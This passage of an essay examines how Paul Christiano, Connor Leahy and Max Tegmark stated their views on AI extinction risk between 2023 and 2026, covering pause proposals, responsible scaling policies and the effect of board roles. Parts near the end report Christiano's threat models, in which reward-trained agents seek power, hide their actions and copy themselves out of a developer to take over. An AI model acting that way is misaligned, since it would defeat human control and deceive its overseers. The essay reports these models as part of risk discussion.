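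Silence could well have this effect. Suppose 60 of 100 experts privately want a halt, but 50 of those 60 talk only about RSPs because they think a halt is hopeless. A politician who consults all 100 will hear only 10 ask for a halt and conclude that most experts oppose one. The supporters' pessimism then helps make a halt less likely.

Leahy and Alfour didn't say how many people had privately agreed with them, so readers could not check the general charge. But the essay included a test of the charge against Christiano, in which anyone who believed that a saner world would stop AGI progress immediately could prove Leahy wrong by writing so in public.

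### What Christiano wrote about a pause

Christiano replied under the essay on 25 October (UTC), about thirteen and a half hours after it appeared, according to the timestamp on a copy of his post. He linked to a piece he had written the week before at several people's request. He said he did not think he had ever hidden his views on the dangers of AI. He often pointed out, he said, that the risk would be lower if people could agree to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this seemed costly and politically difficult.

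The piece was Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), in which he wrote that "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately" until developers were better prepared. He meant a lasting worldwide pause that also covered hardware, and he thought governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of serious risk.

He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. If chip production continued, developers would have more hardware when they resumed and could catch up quickly. Some of the work might also move to countries with laxer rules. But he said governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting policies that would often cause temporary pauses. They might require better security before a company trained a larger model, or limit how fast training compute could grow.

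This comes very close to the statement Leahy had asked for, but Christiano was discussing frontier AI and a pause that could end, whereas Leahy and Alfour wanted all AGI progress to stop. Christiano also openly disagreed with Leahy's position in that he thought the current risk was low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to danger. He wrote the piece before the essay appeared, so he was not changing his position in response to it.

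The promoters of RSPs had not presented them as enough either. In September, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had warned that voluntary commitments would probably be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". But a politician who read that warning would not have learned from it that Christiano thought an immediate pause would be safest.

### Whether he said it loudly enough

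One reader of Christiano's post said that his sentence about a global pause "really needs to be shouted from the rooftops". The reader feared that the public would otherwise think "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) meant it was safe to keep pushing ahead. Another wanted every RSP and every detailed proposal for regulation to include the point, so that anyone with influence over policy would know it.

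Christiano shared some of this concern. He accepted that "responsible scaling policy" might be the wrong name, and that people could reasonably complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not being responsible. He thought it would be bad if the word "responsible" gave people a false sense of security.

Christiano's own figures could also mislead people. He estimated that very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, and a reader asked whether this included the 15% chance he had given in April of ruining the future without a takeover or mass death. Christiano said he did not think an RSP could address those failures. If a policy cut the other 31 points of his April estimate tenfold but left those 15 unchanged, the total would fall from 46% to about 18%, a factor of about two and a half.

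When another reader called the tenfold estimate "wild", Christiano explained that he was imagining international regulation, with a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely difficult. Anthropic's policy, the only published RSP, was far weaker than that. A politician who heard the tenfold figure and then looked up Anthropic's policy would have badly overestimated what it could do. This is a fair criticism of how Christiano promoted RSPs, though it does not show that he hid anything.

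In the same discussion, Christiano said he would vote for stricter protections on any system bigger than LLaMA, a language model Meta had released that year. But he said he wasn't the one deciding, so "I'll say my piece but then move on" to persuading people or finding a workable compromise. A reader replied that he was one of the most influential people on the subject and should not settle for a compromise before trying to change people's minds.

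Other supporters of RSPs made their preferences public. A commenter who had helped draft the testing methods in Anthropic's policy agreed that one company could defend continuing, but did not think it sensible for the world. They wrote that if they ran the world, they would not be scaling up current systems. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted, wrote *We're not ready* because people had asked him to say publicly whether he favoured a pause.

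### Supporting a second-best policy

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Daniel compared RSPs with the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Daniel thought this was honest unless the campaigner misrepresented their preference for $20 elsewhere. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks a perfect society would pause can honestly recommend RSPs for the society we have.

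This is a good defence of Christiano, who had stated his equivalent of the $20. It is a weaker defence of anyone who kept that preference secret, and Leahy and Alfour said they had met people who did.

A commenter under Leahy and Alfour's essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI risk, questioned whether RSP supporters really did privately want a pause. They gave their own rough estimates, which they said they had not considered carefully:

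| What governments do | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
| The American president orders a pause in scaling in 2024 | 25% |
| A law passed in 2024 sets up a good regulator with rules like RSPs | 5% |
| Countries pause all AI progress, including hardware, for at least ten years | 3% |

On these figures, a regulator with RSP-like rules does nearly as well as a worldwide halt and much better than a pause by one country. Someone who believed them would not prefer an American pause, and so would not be hiding such a preference by supporting RSPs. But the comparison is somewhat uneven. The commenter said the 5% depended heavily on the law's details and political support, and a government willing to pass such a law might also be willing to order a better pause.

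Another commenter said they would press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years. But they opposed pressuring others to say the same, because no government has such a button and they thought a general pause would be poor policy. They cited climate change, where scientists had helped by saying the danger was real but, in the commenter's view, pressuring them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm.

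In a similar argument under Christiano's post, one commenter replied that a person can describe the ideal and recommend something else in the same statement. Another answered that this is a lot of nuance for the general public. A slogan may not have room for that nuance, but Christiano included it in a few paragraphs, and a guest on a three-hour podcast has plenty of time to do the same.

### The word "lie"

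Daniel also objected to the essay's language. He argued that most people would call hiding a belief misleading, or perhaps a lie by omission, and that the essay would have been much better with a word like "mislead". He accused the essay of defining its terms so that the other side had to defend a loaded concept. Another member, Alex, complained that the forum too often criticised the style of an unpopular argument and ignored its substance. Alex pointed out that Daniel's comment was by far the most upvoted reply, though it barely touched on whether people should call for a halt.

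Leahy and Alfour's definition is so broad that it also covers harmless omissions. One commenter took iron supplements once a week and rarely mentioned it, so most people who met them presumably assumed they took none, but nobody would call that lying. People have a duty to volunteer a belief only when it matters to the listener and the listener could reasonably expect to hear it. Christiano's opinion of a pause easily meets both conditions for a government considering RSPs.

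Alfour later accepted that the essay had lacked nuance but kept its broad definition of lying. He counted as a lie anything that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By this definition, a person can lie by accident or by sincerely repeating a group's bad arguments, and a "liar" is someone who regularly lies. He allowed that people may lie about their private lives, but wanted much higher standards for discussions of human extinction.

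The broad definition makes the charge easier to prove but much less serious, because it no longer implies bad faith. But the essay's title accuses people of cowardice, and one of its headings is "Lying for Personal Gain". Both accusations are about motives, which the definition leaves out. A commenter noted that most people would not call seeking influence to protect everyone "personal gain", and that the phrase was itself predictably misleading, which would make it a lie by Alfour's definition.

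The same definition creates a problem for the essay's claim of "more than a 10% chance we all die". If Leahy's own estimate was near the 70% median in Conjecture's staff survey, a reader who took 10% as a rough guide to his view would have badly underestimated it. He and Alfour probably chose a low figure so that more people could agree with it, which is a reasonable way to write a joint statement but also a small example of choosing words for their political effect.

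### A more sympathetic criticism

*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is a dialogue about the essay between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Olivia, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year before moving to Washington. Both thought Leahy and Alfour had a point, and Olivia had once made a similar complaint. She had become more sympathetic to people in policy jobs after seeing how hard it was to explain an AI takeover in a short meeting. She had also heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction. She was often tempted to mention her main worry briefly and then talk about terrorists or biological weapons, which were easier to connect to the policies she was recommending.

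Olivia thought this could mislead officials about which danger worried her most, or mislead them by putting true statements in a tone that did not fit. Someone who says that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that governments should balance innovation and safety, does not sound like a person who thinks everyone might die. She called this a missing mood, and doubted that officials who mentioned catastrophic risk in a press release took a 10% chance of doom seriously.

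The same criticism doesn't seem to apply to Christiano's calm manner, because he gave Bankless listeners a number for the deaths he feared, and it alarmed Hoffman. If his warning had been vague, listeners would have had only his calm voice to judge it by.

Habryka and Olivia also doubted that Conjecture met its own standard. Habryka recalled Alfour pressing LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would make diplomacy with OpenAI harder. Olivia said she had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture, but agreed that Conjecture often left out information knowing that this would mislead people. If they were right, Leahy and Alfour were inconsistent, but that doesn't make their argument wrong. Olivia was disappointed that most commenters had discussed Conjecture's hostility instead of whether people should be more open about how worried they were, though she admitted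 that the hostility had got people talking.

### Uncertainty, feasibility and concealment

People in the dispute confused uncertainty, compromise and concealment, which can sound the same. For example, three advisers might each tell a minister that there is some chance of catastrophe and that the government should license large training runs. Anna says "some chance" because she has no idea whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Ben would prefer a ban, and says so when asked, but recommends licensing because he expects parliament to pass nothing stricter. Carl thinks the risk is 50% but says "some chance" to hide this from the minister.

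Anna is uncertain, Ben is recommending what he thinks is feasible, and Carl is concealing a belief. The minister can tell them apart only by asking each of them for a number and their ideal policy, or by comparing what they tell different people.

Even someone's answer to a direct question may not show whether they are being honest about their beliefs. Under Leahy and Alfour's essay, one commenter argued that leaving out an extreme belief is normal in politics, but that playing down the risk when asked about it is a lie. Another replied with the example of a Senate hearing where Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed. Matheny said "I don't know", called it a really difficult question, and then recommended audits and controls on computing power. The second commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs, but was guessing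 what those beliefs were. A third thought it was a stretch to call the answer a lie. Matheny may have been in Anna's position or Carl's, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcript.

The podcasts provide much better evidence about Christiano because his hosts asked him directly and he answered with figures. The list he published a few days after the Bankless interview was consistent with what he had said there, and someone trying to look moderate is unlikely to have published it. When he revised a forecast in front of Patel, or said that his numbers were made up, he was in the same position as Anna.

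Christiano was also in Ben's position when he promoted RSPs, but so were Tegmark and Leahy when they discussed policy. Tegmark asked for a six-month pause, although he thought there was a large chance that humanity would not survive. Leahy proposed to Hoffman a temporary limit on computing power, although he wanted AGI development to stop altogether. Both said openly that they were far more worried than these modest requests might suggest.

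The podcasts contain no clear case of concealment by any of the three, though listeners cannot rule it out because they don't know what the men said in private. Emphasis can also mislead people unintentionally. Patel's description of Christiano's episode listed RSPs but not a pause among its topics, so someone who read only the description would have learned what Christiano recommended but not what he thought safest.

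Leahy and Alfour had better support for their claim that many company leaders privately wanted AGI progress to stop. Tegmark had reported hearing much the same in private, though neither he nor Leahy named the leaders. Those leaders could have done more than Christiano to stop that progress.

### The argument in 2026

Alfour returned to the subject in February 2026 in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026). People had advised the campaign group ControlAI to concentrate on current issues, Alfour wrote, but it had instead spoken to British lawmakers about extinction and superintelligence. In little more than a year it had briefed more than 150 of them, and 112 had supported its campaign. This is good evidence that a campaigner can now mention extinction to a politician without being ridiculed. It is weaker evidence about 2023, when AI was far less capable, and lawmakers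 who accept such a briefing may already be sympathetic.

In *tlevin's shortform*, the forum member tlevin argued that radical demands can backfire by making a speaker's allies look unreasonable too, while a small reform is hard to reverse and makes the next one a smaller request. He or she had the impression that effective groups in Washington work this way, but knew of little systematic evidence on either side.

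In April more people joined the argument. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained of "caginess" and "soft-pedaling" among effective altruists, whose movement has funded much of the research on AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he had not seen much lying or equivocation, and pointed out that Amodei had publicly given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Bensinger answered that few outsiders would know what that meant, and that Amodei had given the number only because an interviewer asked. He wanted people to judge a company by its average public statement, with more weight on the statements it promoted most. He also apologised for having described his opponents' views sloppily.

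By that standard, one frank answer in a long interview counts for little. Christiano's 50-50 chance of "doom" was about as vague as Amodei's phrase, but he soon followed it with his list, without an interviewer asking for it.

In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, David Manheim (2026) took up the dispute on 16 April and mostly sided with Bensinger. He accepted that people can be penalized for expressing some opinions and that this changes over time. He objected to people saying something weaker than they believe because they expect it to make the stronger claim acceptable later. Planning this requires predicting how allies, opponents and journalists will react, and then how each group will react to the others, which Manheim thought hardly anyone could do.

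Manheim's main example was AI risk. For years, he wrote, many effective altruists chose careful words to build credibility before making stronger claims. Then the public suddenly became interested in AI, and people outside the movement began talking about extinction without that preparation. This left the careful speakers with public positions more hedged than their private beliefs. Manheim added that the earlier work had probably built some useful credibility, and that effective altruists had never all agreed on how large the danger was, so some of the hedging was sincere.

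He also noted that a cautious speaker can always say the time is not yet right and never be proved wrong, which makes it easy to mistake fear for good judgement. He advised people who did not want to state a belief to say that they would not discuss it. Christiano had done nearly that when Patel asked what would convince him to hand the future to AI, and he had also explained why.

Manheim applied the same reasoning to exaggeration. Some activists had used the slogan "Defund the Police" to make smaller reforms look moderate, but opponents used it to discredit those reforms. Manheim's warning applies to Leahy, who wanted to shift the Overton window, only if Leahy overstated his beliefs to do so. If he really expected disaster by default, saying so was consistent with Manheim's advice.

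Manheim made an exception for cases with a well-defined audience, a short chain of consequences and quick feedback. Christiano's work on RSPs nearly met these conditions, because he was trying to persuade a handful of companies and could soon see whether they adopted the policies. A podcast guest has a much larger and more varied audience and seldom learns what listeners concluded, so he has less reason to think that understating his views will work.

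## How jobs and affiliations affected what they said

In October 2023, Leahy and Alfour accused Christiano of keeping quiet, and also claimed more generally that people who want influence guard what they say. The three men's jobs seem to fit this claim. Christiano advised AI companies and spoke carefully, Leahy ran a small company outside the leading group and was blunt, and Tegmark led an advocacy institute and argued for a policy. But people also choose jobs that suit their beliefs and their way of talking, which would produce the same pattern. Comparing how each man talked before he took a job and after he changed it could help separate the two explanations.

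### Interests in 2023

Christiano had the most to lose by offending AI companies. His Alignment Research Center could test unreleased models only if developers gave it access, and he was trying to persuade those developers to adopt responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission from commercial pressure. Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the trust will be able to appoint a majority of the directors, although the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

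Patel asked about the trust on air, so his listeners could take it into account. Christiano had also signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, but listeners could not have known this because he did not discuss it publicly until 2026.

Christiano's ties may have affected whom he criticised. He told Patel that if AI systems turned out to be more than tools, the way technology companies are organised was "not an appropriate way to relate to a technology that works that way". This was a harsh criticism of the whole industry, but when he imagined a company creating a new species of minds while "running their business plan for the quarter", he named Google, where he held no post. He may have chosen Google only because it is famous. A promise not to disparage OpenAI would still have left him free to criticise the industry in general, so his harshness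 doesn't show that the promise had no effect.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, also sponsored the episode, advertising 22 jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. It already had ties to Christiano. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that he was one of its technical advisers, and it later funded the Alignment Research Center. The advertisement did not disclose either connection. But an organisation recruiting people to work on AI risk benefits when listeners take the danger seriously, so its sponsorship gave a guest little reason to sound cautious. Patel also questioned Christiano hard, so the sponsorship probably explains little about the interview.

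Leahy had a commercial interest in being blunt. Conjecture was much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, so a limit on computing power would have restricted it less. It was also developing CoEm as a safer alternative to their systems, and fear of those systems would have made CoEm more appealing. But a chief executive can also put off customers by saying that his industry may kill everyone.

Tegmark was a professor at MIT and did not depend on AI companies for his living. But Elon Musk had given his institute $10 million in 2015, and in 2023 Musk both signed the pause letter and founded an AI company, xAI. Because xAI was far behind, a pause for the leading companies would have suited him. That is a reason to doubt Musk's motives more than Tegmark's, since Tegmark wanted every important developer to stop.

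### Whether the job or the style came first

Christiano was already worried and measured before he worked for OpenAI. In 2016, as a doctoral student, he wrote that he was "extremely unhappy" with "a significant risk of trouble". He felt strongly about the danger but described it mildly, much as he did on the podcasts seven years later, so he did not learn to hedge from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Christiano's style may instead have helped him get the jobs. In September 2026 one reader attributed part of his career to writing about AI risk in a way that was respectable and "never rhetorically alarming". A company or government looking for a safety adviser would prefer someone like that to Leahy. This would explain why the most cautious speaker had the best connections, even if no employer ever changed what he said. It would also give younger researchers a reason to sound like Christiano even if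 they were less uncertain than he was.

Leahy and Tegmark helped to found the organisations they led. Tegmark's existed to address fears he already had, but it is less clear whether Leahy's job influenced his views. He changed his mind about publishing models at around the time he moved from EleutherAI to Conjecture, which had commercial reasons to keep its work secret. He also had safety reasons for the change, and the timing can't show which mattered more.

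### From government to the OpenAI board

In April 2024 Christiano left the Anthropic trust and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He was still a senior technical adviser there in September 2026, when he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business.

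The OpenAI Foundation also announced that Christiano would join its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety throughout OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. This overstated his power, because he is only a nonvoting observer on the company's board. He also agreed that in his government job he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, which had been a large part of his work there. He therefore gave up some influence in government to gain influence at OpenAI.

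By then Christiano was already saying much less in public. One reader had the impression that he largely stopped commenting online around when he joined the government. Someone looked for another researcher with similar views who still wrote as much as he once had, and found nobody suitable. His jobs may have affected how often he spoke more than how he spoke. People who relied on his judgement heard little from him while he was becoming much more worried.

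On 9 September, Christiano (2026) warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought developers might fully automate AI research in several months to several years. The systems doing the research could then improve themselves, and within six months this might produce more progress in algorithms than the world had seen since 2017, when researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He expected this to lead to superintelligence.

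His other reason was that developers were training AI agents to maximize reward. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it had done. He had long considered this possible in theory and said recent incidents suggested the risk was more than theoretical. If developers built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

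This is a starker warning than he gave Bankless or Patel in 2023, but he again used conditions, ranges and a probability. In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these figures expressed his subjective beliefs and were "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates". He had given almost the same caveat with his list in April 2023.

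Putting the percentages in a footnote was a small but unhelpful change. His 2023 post was mainly about the numbers, but the main text in 2026 refers only to a "meaningful risk", which a reader could take to mean 1% or 50%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes that phrase and "Most people could die", but neither of the footnote's percentages.

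His comment for the OpenAI Foundation's announcement was much milder. He said that AI had advanced very rapidly, that alignment remained "a difficult technical problem" and that he was excited to help. Axios quoted this comment, so its readers would not have guessed that he thought humanity might lose control of AI within a year. The setting clearly affected his words, but someone trying to hide his opinion would not have published the blunter version under his own name.

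### Comparing the figures with those of 2023

The 4% and 15% figures cover different periods from the 22% chance of takeover that Christiano gave in 2023, so they don't by themselves show that he had become more relaxed.

| Date | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | No deadline | Some effort to prevent it | 22% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
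| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed | "significantly more than" 10% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | "maybe" one in three |

The 22% had no deadline, whereas the figures from September 2026 cover only disasters before September 2027 and September 2029. A slightly lower chance of disaster within three years can be far more alarming than a higher chance with no deadline.

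By a rough calculation, his estimate for this decade seems to have at least doubled. In October 2023 he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere. If he would have given twice that, 30%, for powerful AI by then, multiplying by 22% gives a chance of less than 7% that powerful AI would arrive by 2030 and lead to a takeover. His new estimate is 15%, for a period that ends several months earlier. The calculation ignores the possibility that AI would be more dangerous if it came sooner.

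Christiano returned to Patel's podcast on 16 November and said the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His estimate may have risen from September's 4%, since he pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results by AI systems in about a month. But his words are also consistent with no change, because 4% is closer in ratio to 10% (a factor of 2.5) than to 1% (a factor of 4). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned his answer into a single figure, and anyone who compares that figure with September's will conclude that his estimate more than doubled in ten weeks.

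Christiano's higher estimate, which assumes developers go at full speed, also fits his other figures. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year and half of those cases end in disaster, the risk is about 17%.

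### What had changed in his view

Semafor presented Christiano's September warning as a reversal by someone who had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and "be made safe". Semafor was right about the pace, since in 2023 he expected slower change than Yudkowsky did. But he also put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 46%, which is too high to describe him as believing that AI would be safe. Mowshowitz is more convincing when he writes that, except for the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

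Christiano's account of how a takeover might happen had also changed. On Bankless in 2023, he thought AI would most likely kill people after they had deployed it everywhere. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes the scenario Christiano gave Patel in November, in which a swarm of AI agents inside a developer takes control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over internet infrastructure and overthrow the American government. This would give people much less warning, because the danger could begin before the company had released the system. Häggström adds that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing was.

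### The criticism and his replies

Several people who read the September statement thought the new job would make Christiano less candid. One of them, a safety researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that such ties had led researchers, including Christiano and the critic, "to behave in low-integrity ways". The critic had resigned from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where Christiano's ideas were influential. The critic believed that AI companies had captured much of the safety field and that the first remedy was to discuss those companies honestly. They saw Christiano's decision to join the board as a commitment not to discuss the companies honestly.

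Christiano's writing offers evidence both for and against the view that his affiliations affected what he said. He said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify. But he also said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and he praised its leaders for taking the issues seriously. Someone without a board seat would have had no reason to stay neutral about those practices.

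He evidently told readers that he had softened his tone because he was a director. One reader found it funny that he had done this just as newspapers were reporting crimes by rogue AI systems. Another replied that the statement was still stark by his standards, and suggested that the job might have made his writing milder while the approaching danger made it harsher. So although he sounded more alarmed than in 2023, the job may still have affected what he wrote.

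The complaint about Christiano's non-disparagement agreement is the most serious, because he had kept the agreement from the public. A commenter named Ben raised it, and another reader said it was evidence against Christiano's willingness to blow the whistle. Christiano admitted that he had not addressed it publicly and gave a long explanation with a timeline, which the worried reader found "pretty reasonable".

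Somebody else then asked about money. They claimed that the standard agreement also barred former staff from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees and investors, and let the company make their shares worthless if they revealed the agreement. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it but disagreed with this legal and practical analysis. He said he had held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still had none. That rules out one conflict of interest in his government work, but it doesn't show whether he held shares when he recorded the 2023 podcasts. Even someone who wasn't influenced by such an agreement should have told listeners about it so that they could judge for themselves.

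### Trading public voice for influence

One of the readers who had noticed his silence also defended it. They wrote that it might be reasonable for some thoughtful people to work inside governments and companies and try to make them more sensible, even "at the cost of their public voice", while others stayed independent and told the public what they thought. Another reader replied that it was crazy that people had to choose.

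This division of labour is sensible if the insiders have real influence. On paper, the Safety and Security Committee has a lot. According to the summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, the committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's other rules would permit it. Whitmer worried that part-time directors would lack the "intestinal fortitude" to use this power under pressure from investors. A reader of Christiano's statement saw another gap, arguing that most of the danger comes from training models and running them internally, before any release. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, supports that argument.

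OpenAI's history is another reason for doubt. Its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, less than three weeks after Christiano's first interview with Patel came out. Stokel-Walker recounts that employees revolted, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Their legal power to dismiss a chief executive was not enough to make the decision last. A director with a good public reputation might be harder to overrule, which is one reason not to give up a public voice entirely.

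In November, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms because their security was too weak to prevent theft. Constantin quotes him: "I think they should stop that right now". He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. If the companies later had to slow down for safety, a rival could steal the work and race ahead. He thought fixing this would take months, possibly a year.

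This is hard to reconcile with the charge that he had promised not to speak plainly about AI companies. He embarrassed the company whose board he had joined two months earlier, and asked it to stop some of its most valuable work. He was more specific about OpenAI's faults than he had been in the 2023 passages about companies, when he was not on its board. He did withhold some things. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say where anyone stood. Listeners cannot tell what else he knew as a director and left out.

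This proposal was also closer to Tegmark's than anything Christiano had said in 2023, because he wanted particular companies to stop a particular activity immediately. The signatories of the pause letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, whereas Christiano wanted the companies to wait until they had made their work much harder to steal.

### Leahy and Tegmark since 2023

Leahy and Tegmark also called for stronger measures as AI improved, although neither had joined a government or a leading AI company. This suggests that Christiano took a harder line in 2026 more because of events than because of his new job.

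By 2025 Tegmark's institute had moved from asking for a pause to asking for a ban on superintelligence. The July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of any company, a C+, and gave no company more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

Tegmark's style changed in one respect. In 2023 he used words such as "probably" when he discussed extinction. In 2025 he gave a number with a condition attached, as Christiano had, saying that a race to AGI would have a more than 90% chance of ending with people losing control of the Earth. That was far higher than any of Christiano's numbers.

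Leahy's position changed less. In 2023 he asked for a temporary limit on computing power, and by 2026 he was arguing for a ban on superintelligence, but he had wanted AGI development to stop all along.
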